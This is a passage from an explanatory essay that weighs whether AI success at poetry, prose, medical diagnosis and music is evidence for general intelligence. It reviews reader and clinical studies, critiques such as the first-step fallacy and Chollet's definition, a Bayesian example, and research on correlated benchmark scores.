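Trained readers sometimes find AI poems less natural than human ones. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) describes a blind test in which five Korean-literature majors ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set held a human poem, a poem GPT-5.2 wrote from a plain prompt, and one it wrote with guidance about form. A first place earned two points and a second place one, so a judge ranking at random would give each kind about 40 points. The plain poems averaged 26.2, the guided ones 45.0 and the human ones 48.8. The gap between the guided and human poems was not statistically significant, though with only five judges it could still be real. GPT-5.2 could evidently write more convincing poems with guidance about form than from a plain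 prompt.

A much larger experiment showed a similar split between plain prompting and extra work in prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American writing programmes and three general-purpose models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The judges were 28 readers with the same graduate training and 516 general readers with a college education. They compared one human and one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which. In one condition, the models received instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works.

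The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | AI system | Chose AI for style | Chose AI for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing graduates | Prompted | about 29% | about 27% |
| General readers | Prompted | about 51% | about 57% |
| Writing graduates | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
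| General readers | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

The writing graduates strongly preferred the human passages until the model was fine-tuned on the particular author's work. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the change to the loss of clichés and other habits of machine writing. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers barely agreed on which passages were better, so their result is an average over very different tastes. A 450-word passage also doesn't test whether a model can keep a novel coherent.

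This experiment also complicates the distinction between narrow and general systems, because a copy of ChatGPT fine-tuned on one novelist is probably best described as a general-purpose model adapted to one task. It is in some ways a specialised tool, rather like Cope's composing program EMI with one composer's scores loaded. But EMI had only those scores to work with, while ChatGPT could already write English prose about almost anything, and specialising it cost a median of $81 in computing per author.

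Later tests with general readers had similar results but weaker designs. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults rate short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. In two further experiments, described in the Greek magazine LiFO's *Έρευνα*, 905 adults tried to identify which of two stories ChatGPT had written. About 40% got it right in one experiment and 52% in the other. With only three stories on each side, a different choice of human stories could have changed the ratings.

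The test with the most participants was an online quiz in The New York Times, with five pairs of short passages. According to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*, more than 86,000 people took it and 54% preferred the AI passages. Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, called the quiz "a deeply defective experiment", but still thought that most people would have trouble identifying well-prompted AI writing and probably like it better. The research seems to support his view, except when trained readers judge the output of a plain prompt.

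### Diagnosis

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), which interviews patients and suggests what might be wrong, shows how text-based diagnosis has moved towards general-purpose models. The version tested in its first large trial, which Nature published in 2025, was a language model with additional training on medical conversations. Actors playing patients typed to AMIE or to one of 20 primary care doctors, across 159 scenarios. AMIE was more accurate than the doctors, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures.

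Doctors seldom interview patients by typing, so a text-only trial may understate their ability. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot study in which AMIE and primary care doctors consulted with actors by text, audio and video. Automated grading gave the doctors 57.5% for history taking by text and 77.5% by audio. AMIE scored 78.3% in both, so its lead nearly disappeared when the doctors could talk.

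The doctors' marks for reasoning and diagnosis did not improve in the same way. They scored 75% in text and 76.2% with video, where AMIE scored 97.5%. The margins of error were wide and a program did the marking, so the exact gap is not very reliable. But the pilot gives some reason to think typing was not the doctors' main problem with diagnosis.

In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft created a harder exercise from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or a model started with a short summary and had to request every further finding or test. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, solved about 79% of the cases unaided. When Microsoft added software that made the model act as a panel of doctors with different roles, it solved 80% at a far lower cost for tests, and 85.5% in the most accurate setting. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 20%.

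The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not use search engines, reference books or colleagues. A generalist would normally refer many of these cases to a specialist, so a good generalist could still do poorly on them unaided. The result is more useful as evidence that the ability came mostly from o3 itself, which did nearly as well without Microsoft's software as with it.

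The newest AMIE trial, reported in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), involved real patients. It used a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5, Google's general-purpose model, with no medical fine-tuning. Its developers specialised it through instructions and a set sequence of stages, from taking the history to explaining the possible diagnoses. During the conversation it keeps a summary of the patient, a list of likely diagnoses and a record of what it still needs to know. It uses these to choose its next question, which MYCIN needed hand-written rules to do.

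Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation on a shared screen and could interrupt. No supervisor had to stop a chat on safety grounds, though one corrected AMIE after it described a patient's past surgery as upcoming. Ninety-eight patients kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 88 cases (90%) and was its first suggestion in 55 (56%).

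Evaluators compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses with those of the clinicians these patients went on to see, without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in quality. They also found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

It is hard to say who had the advantage. The clinicians could examine the patient, whereas AMIE had only the chat. But the clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and suggested diagnoses before the appointment, and most of those who answered a survey had looked at them, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's. The 90% figure has the same problem, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and the recorded diagnosis in those cases might be the judgement of a clinician who had read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy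 tended to be somewhat lower in the 46 cases that a test did confirm, but it was still high.

The patients were also a selected group, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and Brodeur and colleagues excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. The trial supports the claim that a general-purpose model can produce a good list of possible diagnoses for a fairly routine patient while a doctor supervises. It did not test what happens when a patient relies on the model alone.

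A study led by Andrew Bean at Oxford came closer to testing that. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always pick the right answer when the model offered it.

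This doesn't contradict the AMIE results. AMIE's developers designed it to lead the interview, and it passed its suggestions to a doctor. Bean's participants had to decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe. The models in his study were also older, and a newer one might ask better questions. But the experiment is a good reason not to use a model's score on written cases to judge how much it will help a sick person at home. In written cases, as in MYCIN's meningitis test, somebody has already picked out the relevant facts.

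Specialised systems still do useful work on medical images. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage without needing a specialist to interpret them. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, could read most of them. In the group with AI support, radiologists detected 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. Both programs are narrow AI. The retinal program can't interpret a mammogram, and neither program can ask a patient about symptoms. General-purpose models can now accept images and video too, so specialised systems may not keep this role.

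### Recorded music

EMI produced notes, which somebody then had to perform. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes the step from producing symbols such as notes to producing sound as a major technical advance, and names Suno and Udio as commercial services that rely on it. A user types a description of a song, and the service returns a finished recording in a choice of genres and languages, with vocals if the user wants them.

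Suno and Udio reveal little about how their models work, but researchers have published designs for comparable systems. MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, has a fairly simple design. One program compresses recordings into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with four numbers from a fixed list. A second program learns to predict these numbers from the earlier ones and a written description of the music. A decoder then turns the predicted numbers back into sound. At 200 numbers a second, a three-minute song would take 36,000 numbers. Other generators start from random noise and remove it in stages until music is left.

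Some music generators predict the next number in a recording, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. The main difference is that a music generator learns from recordings and produces sound. A language model that has learned from text can write lyrics, suggest chords or set out a tune in written notation, but a musician or another program has to turn these into a recording. A music generator can sing about an illness in several languages but can't diagnose it, so it is still narrow AI, even though it covers far more styles than EMI did.

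Listeners often fail to recognise AI songs. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), people heard one human song and one AI song and had to say which was the AI's. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of music by independent artists, assembled before Suno existed. When the pairs were random, listeners did no better than guessing. They did better when the two songs were similar, perhaps because they could compare the voices and production without being distracted by a difference in genre. They mentioned clues such as repetitive structure and synthetic-sounding vocals.

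This is a stronger result for machine music than the 1997 vote in Oregon, because the test used many songs instead of three pieces and the machine supplied the performance as well as the notes. It still shows only that a song can pass as the work of an independent artist, not that listeners would choose to hear it again. Listeners also did better when the paired songs were similar, which suggests that the recordings still contained audible clues.

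The claim that recorded music comes mainly from specialised generators is less certain than the claims about verse and diagnosis. The studies of 2025 treat Suno and Udio as the leading services, but developers have since added more kinds of sound to general-purpose products. A chatbot that offers to make a song may also be passing the request to a separate music model, as Google's Gemini app does with Lyria. The user sees one assistant that can discuss a rash and record a ballad, but the ballad comes from a system that only makes music, so to that extent the product is still a collection of separate skills.

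## Skill at one task and general intelligence

According to premise 2 of the everyday argument, AI that composes music, writes poetry or diagnoses illness is evidence that somebody can build a system with general deductive power. Critics mostly accept that AI can do these tasks but dispute that this is evidence that such a system can be built.

### The first-step fallacy

The objection began in machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organised the field's first international conference in 1952. Researchers quickly and easily built a mechanical dictionary that converted a text into another language piece by piece, and many believed they would soon have a working translation system. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quotes Bar-Hillel's explanation of why they were wrong. They had solved many problems, but those were the simplest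 ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel (1960) gave up on the original goal in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

He drew from this experience a general warning about "the fallacy of the first step". According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he argued that it is usually a much shorter step from not doing something to doing it badly than from doing it badly to doing it well. People who see a machine quickly learn to do something badly assume that it will do it well if they just wait.

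In 1967 Bar-Hillel planned to argue in a talk that nobody can deduce from a chess program's good first six or seven moves that it will play the rest of the game well. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT told the same conference that his colleague Richard Greenblatt had written a program as good as a talented player with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted in his talk that he seemed to have made a blunder, and later went to MIT to play the program himself. It made its opening moves within a second or so, all of them by the book. On the tenth move he got fed up and played something no expert would recommend. The program ran for about a minute and a half and then made such a bad move that he was clearly going to win. Until then, he could not have told from its moves whether it could play chess or only repeat an opening.

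The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a similar pattern in much of early AI research. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The next year Simon and two colleagues presented a chess program that was supposedly good in the opening. They concluded from their work on chess and logic programs that a composing program would need only "moderate extrapolation" from what already existed. Dreyfus reports that their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years later than he expected.

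In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus went further than Bar-Hillel. He wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance that you will reach the sky if you keep going, and that there was no reason to think AI researchers were making any progress towards their goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said that counting every improved program as progress towards AI was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes this comparison in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

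The monkey in the Dreyfus brothers' comparison does get a few metres closer to the moon by climbing a tree, but a taller tree would gain it only a few metres more. Reaching the moon takes a rocket, and practice at climbing doesn't help anyone build one. Bar-Hillel's objection was different, because he warned that good translation was further from bad translation than it looked, but patient researchers might still achieve it. The Dreyfus brothers doubted that the researchers' methods could reach their goal at all.

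### Mitchell's objection to the continuum

Mitchell's paper describes four fallacies about AI. The first is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. If it did, any advance in a chess program would be progress towards general AI. Mitchell gives examples of people talking as though this were true. One account described Deep Blue as the start of an AI revolution, IBM called its quiz-playing system Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and someone called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence.

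She gives this objection only a few paragraphs, and most of the support for it comes from elsewhere in her paper. One part is about shortcuts. A system that learns from examples may find a statistical pattern that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons, like the neural network that supposedly learned to tell the time of day instead of spotting tanks. Its test scores are excellent until the circumstances change. Another part is about common sense, by which she means basic knowledge about objects, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations. She thought common sense had always been the obstacle that optimists failed to foresee, and that nobody yet knew how to give it to a machine.

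*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which she made the same objection more cautiously. There may be significant differences between a chess computer's intelligence and the kind people use in everyday life, and advances in the first may not apply to the second. This is easier to defend than a flat denial of any continuum, because it allows that some advances carry over. But it gives no grounds for dismissing a feat in advance, so somebody has to examine each one to find out what produced it.

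### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Kasparov's assumption that anyone who masters one hard task can master others is fairly reasonable when applied to people. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why it fails for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using general abilities that could have been used to learn something else. Psychologists have also known since the early twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. But a program can play chess equally well without those general abilities, in which case its skill at chess is not evidence of its other abilities.

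Early AI researchers made the same assumption as Kasparov. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, which reports that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected great chess playing to reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour. One of them, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell, listed what chess involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet says that people do use these abilities when they play chess. Deep Blue instead won by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Its builders learned how to make a chess machine but not much about human thought.

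Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. The measure also depends on the range of tasks the system can learn and how much those tasks differ from anything it has encountered before.

Suppose two programs that start with no knowledge of cards reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, at least at card games. If its developer had secretly written a strategy guide for the game into its code, the comparison would not show which program is more intelligent.

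The card game illustrates two ways in which developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it. They can build knowledge into the system or give it more data. The simplest case of built-in knowledge is a chatbot whose programmer has written an answer to every question it can recognise. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet points out that the developer of such a program can work out how to solve that type of puzzle and then code the solution. Because the intelligence involved is the developer's, the program can't go on to work out a quite different kind of puzzle, as the developer could.

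It is less obvious that a system can gain skill from data without gaining general intelligence, because a system that learns from data looks more like a student. Chollet's example is a large lookup table that stores situations along with the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and returns that response. This is a sort of learning, and it generalises a little, since the new situation needn't match exactly. If developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for a video game, they can fill the table so densely that there is always a good match. The table will then play that game superbly, but it will be no better at learning a second game than it was when it was empty.

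OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years' worth of practice and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's 100 or more characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet sorts systems by how far they can go beyond the cases they or their developers have met:

| Degree of generalisation | What the system can handle | Example |
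|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations that hold no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that goes through every possibility |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen |
| Broad | Situations its creators could not foresee, across a family of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | New tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People |

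The early composing and diagnosis programs belong in the second row. MYCIN could handle new patients, but only those with the kinds of infection it was built for. Its skill came from rules its developers wrote by hand, and EMI's came mostly from the Bach chorales Cope gave it. Supporting premise 2 would take evidence about systems in the last row, or at least the third.

This also helps answer Cope's complaint that listeners changed their definitions after hearing EMI. Other AI researchers have complained for decades that as soon as a machine does something clever, critics say it wasn't really thinking. Chollet replies that the complaint confuses intelligence with what intelligence produces. A listener can therefore admire EMI's chorale and credit the thinking to Cope and Bach without contradiction.

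Some researchers use the word "intelligent" more broadly. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues report, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute described intelligence as acquiring rules and representations that help solve problems, and he was readier than other speakers to call competence in a narrow domain intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred "know what to do when you don't know what to do", and noted that even insect larvae perform tasks whose purpose they don't understand. MYCIN may well count as intelligent on Krakauer's definition, but it still can't treat a broken leg, so calling it intelligent doesn't support premise 2, which is about general deductive power.

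A harder problem for Chollet's account is that a model may learn many skills at once. In 2019 he thought that the neural networks of the day were much like the lookup table, and that nobody could collect enough examples for messy tasks such as driving. But written text contains examples of a huge number of tasks, from sonnets to case histories, and a model trained on most of it may acquire thousands of skills. Somebody who used such a model every day might rarely ask for anything its training hadn't covered. The difference between broad skill and general intelligence would show only on tasks that the text didn't prepare it for. Chollet allowed that later neural networks might generalise more strongly, but he said that high skill alone couldn't demonstrate it. He built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose scores are at least meant to measure generalisation.

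### Moravec's paradox

Composing and diagnosis appear in the everyday argument because people find them hard, which may be a poor reason to choose them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving things and moving about. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

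His explanation, which Mitchell quotes, is that animals have had about a billion years to evolve the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement, and these work so well that people don't notice them. Deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. People judge how hard a task is by conscious effort, so they rate long division as hard and picking out a friend's face in a crowd as easy. But it is easier to program a machine to do long division than to recognize a face in a crowd.

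A person needs years of training to choose an antibiotic for meningitis or write four-part harmony, and far less to notice that a patient is frightened. If Moravec's paradox is right, machines were always likely to do the first two early, and the public's amazement is a bad measure of how far AI has come. In Chollet's terms, the tasks that impress people most have often been those for which specialists had already written down the rules or collected many examples.

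The paradox describes the order in which machines have become able to do different tasks, but it doesn't set a permanent limit on what they can do. In 2021, Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines. By 2025, AMIE was interviewing patients in a Boston clinic.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on Mitchell's paper, agreed that the paradox is important and underrated. But he thought it also implied that mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go did despite their reputation. Someone objected that chess and Go are finite games with a fixed board, whereas mathematics and physics have no such limits. That difference matters for Chollet's question of how many examples a developer can generate, but it doesn't settle whether mathematics is hard for a machine, since the paradox shows that people aren't good at guessing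 what is hard for machines.

### Many kinds of intelligence

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, makes a different argument against the continuum in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He says that people who expect machines to overtake humanity imagine intelligence as a single scale, rather like IQ, with each species at some point on it and AI slowly moving up. Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, he thinks intelligence has many dimensions, so describing a system takes a list of scores, one for each ability. Deep Blue would have an enormous score for chess and zero for everything else, including moving the pieces. Bundy gives similar descriptions of Watson, of a self-driving car that won a race in 2007, and of AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

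On this view, the question "how intelligent is AlphaGo?" has no single answer, and a higher score at Go doesn't change its scores at other tasks. Bundy worried that people who see a machine win at Go will assume it is smart in other ways too, and will trust it outside its field. A medical program might recommend the wrong treatment if people rely on it for a disease it doesn't cover.

He is right that one score doesn't determine the others, but scores on many dimensions can still be related, as human abilities tend to be. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Running a marathon, swimming and throwing a basketball are different abilities, but he would expect people who are good at one to be better than average at the others, which is why it makes sense to call somebody fit. Whether the abilities of AI systems go together is a factual question, and the answer may differ between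 kinds of system.

Bundy thought general AI was possible, because he believed that science could in principle understand everything in human thought and that machines could then copy it. But he had lived through too many waves of enthusiasm to expect it soon, and he doubted that anyone would need it. Engineers achieved flight with aeroplanes and helicopters without having to build an artificial bird. He predicted a "zoo" of different machines, each suited to its own task, with people to coordinate them and to notice when a task was beyond a machine's abilities.

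Recorded music has more or less followed Bundy's prediction. An assistant that passes a request for a song to a separate music model resembles what he calls the "Big Switch", a program that sends each job to the right specialist. He said most researchers thought this inadequate, because people combine their abilities instead of switching between them. Unlike with music, one model both writes poetry and diagnoses illness, which he did not expect in 2017. He also predicted that the areas where machines are very stupid would shrink without ever disappearing, and nothing so far contradicts that.

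### Replies to the critics

Ngo's main disagreement with Mitchell was about GPT-3. He thought it was misguided to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence, because it was capable of few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, a user includes a few examples of a task in the request, and the model does the task without further training or reprogramming. For instance, the user might make up a rule, reversing the word order of a sentence and removing any colour words, and show three sentences before and after. If the model then transforms a fourth sentence correctly, it has picked up the rule from those three examples.

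This reply in effect applies Chollet's standard. If general intelligence is largely the ability to learn new things efficiently, a system that learns from three examples has some of that ability. Deep Blue had none, and no number of examples would have taught it to reverse a sentence. So Mitchell's objection could be right about Deep Blue but wrong about GPT-3. Ngo agreed with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little.

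It is hard to count the examples GPT-3 learned from, because it had already processed a vast amount of text before the user typed in the three sentences, and some of that text may have contained similar exercises. Chollet's definition counts all of it as experience. A tester can reduce the problem by making up stranger rules, but it is hard to be certain that nothing similar appeared in the training text. Few-shot learning is a better sign of generality than a chess title, but how much better depends on how new the task was.

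*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is an older and much ruder reply. Papert objected to questions of the form "can computers play chess, yes or no?" Some computers could play chess to some degree, he wrote, and a sensible critic would ask how well and on what size of machine. He reported that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press. He also argued that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from the weak ones of the first decade, without considering what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Papert thought researchers could reasonably treat success in a limited area as a sign of how to proceed.

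Papert turned out to be right about chess. Dreyfus had included it among the activities he thought digital computers couldn't master, and Deep Blue, a digital computer, mastered it. But limited success at chess had led only to greater success at chess. Improving Deep Blue's search would not have produced a program that could write a play.

Bar-Hillel's original example, translation, also had a mixed outcome. In 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines. The systems that do it are neural networks that learn from data rather than improved mechanical dictionaries. Bar-Hillel was right that the first step he had seen didn't lead to good translation, but anyone who concluded that no machine would ever translate well was wrong.

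Another reply is that pointing out the first-step fallacy shows only that success isn't guaranteed. Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill gives no *assurance* of reaching the sky, but people who offer a feat as evidence aren't claiming that success is assured. A student who passes her first-year exams may still fail her degree, but she is more likely to get it than a student who failed them. Dreyfus also claimed that there was no reason to think AI researchers were making any progress, but this doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee.

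This is correct, and it defeats the fallacy as a general argument against premise 2, but it doesn't show that any particular feat is good evidence. The monkey in the tree has no guarantee of reaching the moon either, and its climb doesn't make a landing any more likely. Using a feat as evidence therefore requires some way to distinguish the monkey's case from the student's.

### Weighing a feat with Bayes's rule

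Bayes's rule makes the distinction exact. The numbers here are illustrative. Let H be the hypothesis that the methods behind a program lead to general AI, and suppose an observer gives H a probability of 0.2 before seeing what the program can do.

The program composes a chorale that an audience takes for Bach. She thinks this feat had a probability of 0.9 if H is true. But she also thinks that good programmers with a database of Bach could probably have managed it using methods that lead nowhere else, so she gives it a probability of 0.8 if H is false. Her new probability for H is

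(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22.

Now suppose that the program had instead learned an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples, and that its developers had no idea what the task would be. She gives this feat a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. The result is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60.

The chorale barely changed her estimate, while the second feat tripled it, even though the second feat was less likely than the chorale if H is true. The second feat is strong evidence because it was six times as likely if H is true as if H is false. The chorale was only 1.125 times as likely.

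A feat can also be astonishing without being evidence that a machine's methods lead to general AI. Suppose someone who had never seen a computer put the probability that its methods lead to general AI at 0.2. She might give it a 0.01 chance of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers in a moment, whether or not they do. She would be amazed when it succeeded, but her estimate would stay at 0.2.

People who make the everyday argument usually mention several feats, but these can hardly be combined as evidence. EMI, Racter and MYCIN used different methods, so each feat concerns a different H. If three feats like the chorale were independent evidence for the same H, they would raise its probability from 0.2 to about 0.26. A general-purpose model that writes verse and also discusses symptoms is better evidence than three separate programs, because one method produced both skills. A sceptic can still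 reply that the model's training text included many poems and much medical writing.

H is narrower than premise 2, because premise 2 does not specify a method. Bundy could have thought H almost certainly false for every program he knew of and still expected a general AI one day.

Two observers may disagree about the 0.8, the number that matters most in the first calculation. They can settle some of that disagreement by finding out how the program works. An observer who learns that EMI joined up pieces of Bach's own chorales has good reason to think it could have composed a convincing chorale with no general ability. Hearing another convincing chorale gives her no such information. She would learn more by giving the program something its programmer hadn't prepared it for, as Bar-Hillel did on the tenth move.

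## Evidence on whether competence spreads between tasks

Since Bar-Hillel's chess game at MIT, researchers have tested on a much larger scale how far a machine's skill at one task extends to others. They have applied one learning method to several games, compared the scores of hundreds of models, trained a model in one subject and tested it in others, and invented games that were new to every model.

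### From Deep Blue to MuZero

A narrow program can come from a general method. In the case of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, both the program and the method were narrow. IBM's engineers, helped by chess grandmasters, wrote and tuned the formula Deep Blue used to judge a position, and they built special chips to search through moves. Little of that work would have helped anyone build a program to play Go.

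The AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo, which acquired most of its skill by learning. Its developers trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having the program play against itself. The design was still specific to Go and depended on human games. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and no human games. The same algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) well enough to beat a leading program at each.

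AlphaZero learns chess through a cycle that uses nothing specific to chess except the rules. A neural network takes in a position and estimates how promising each legal move is and who is likely to win. These estimates are worthless at first because the network starts with random settings. The program plays a whole game against itself, using the estimates to guide a search through possible moves at each turn. Searching several moves ahead usually produces better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the moves selected by the search and the final result. This improves the estimates that guide the next search.

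MuZero, from 2019, didn't need the rules either, as DeepMind gave it only the legal moves in the current position. It learned to predict whatever mattered for choosing a move, such as who would win, and searched through those predictions instead of real positions. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and exceeded the previous best performance on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

DeepMind used the same AlphaZero method to train a separate network for each game, but skill at one game did not carry over to another. The network that had played 44 million games of chess against itself couldn't play Go at all, and the Go network had to start from random settings.

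This is still better evidence for premise 2 than Deep Blue was, because engineers who can use one method for many tasks are closer to a general system than engineers who must start again for each. But AlphaZero's method requires a task with a clear result and almost unlimited practice. Medicine doesn't allow that much practice, because a program can't learn by trying treatments on 44 million patients.

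### One model trained to predict text

Training on text avoids part of this limit, because people have already written practice material for most subjects. The model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage by giving every possible next word a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word the writer used. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

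Predicting how a text continues takes many different skills, which nobody had to define as separate tasks. If a passage breaks off after "The capital of Mali is", knowing some geography helps. If a web page gives a sentence in French and then starts it again in English, being able to translate helps. If a case report mentions fever, a stiff neck and a rash, medical knowledge helps, because such a report will often go on to name meningitis.

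Developers used to build one system to translate, another to summarise and another to answer questions. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes how models trained on fairly unfiltered web text overtook these specialised systems.

This was a bigger step than MuZero for premise 2, because a single trained network had all the skills. But the skills may have little to do with one another. A model might learn geography from pages about geography and diagnosis from case reports, with neither skill helping the other, like the three narrow programs that the laboratory puts in one box. Or it might learn something from one subject that helps with the other.

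### Whether scores on different tests rise together

If skills depend on a shared ability, a model that is good at one task should usually be good at others. Researchers check this by looking for a common factor. For example, if pupils who do well in history also tend to do well in physics and French, a teacher can predict each pupil's separate marks fairly well from one overall number. That number is a common factor, and the share of the variation in marks that it explains measures how well it predicts them.

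The share depends on the correlations between exams. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. If every pair among K exams has the same positive correlation r, the best single number explains

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variation. With five unrelated exams this comes to 20%. With five exams that all correlate at 0.75, it comes to 80%. (Some studies use a stricter method that leaves out whatever is peculiar to each exam, which gives a lower figure.)

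In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) examined the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variation. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40% to 50%.

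The factor was stronger in the models than it usually is in people. This may be partly because the tests were alike. Nine of the 12 came from a single collection of multiple-choice exams, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac gave this as a reason not to call the factor "artificial general intelligence". They also left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or something more like a good education.

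Other researchers have found the same pattern with different models and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), so there is little doubt that a model's scores tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI used a more varied set of benchmarks, including coding, advanced mathematics and office tasks, and found that a single component explained about half the variation. Epoch estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which might make the models look more consistent than they are. But its *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 within the same category.

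It is much less clear why language models' scores on different tasks correlate. Large libraries have more cookery books and more law books than small ones, so the two holdings correlate across libraries even though cookery books don't teach law. Language models' scores could likewise correlate without competence at one task improving another. A larger model can retain more about every subject its training text covers, and developers train on overlapping collections of text, so a better collection may improve many scores at once.

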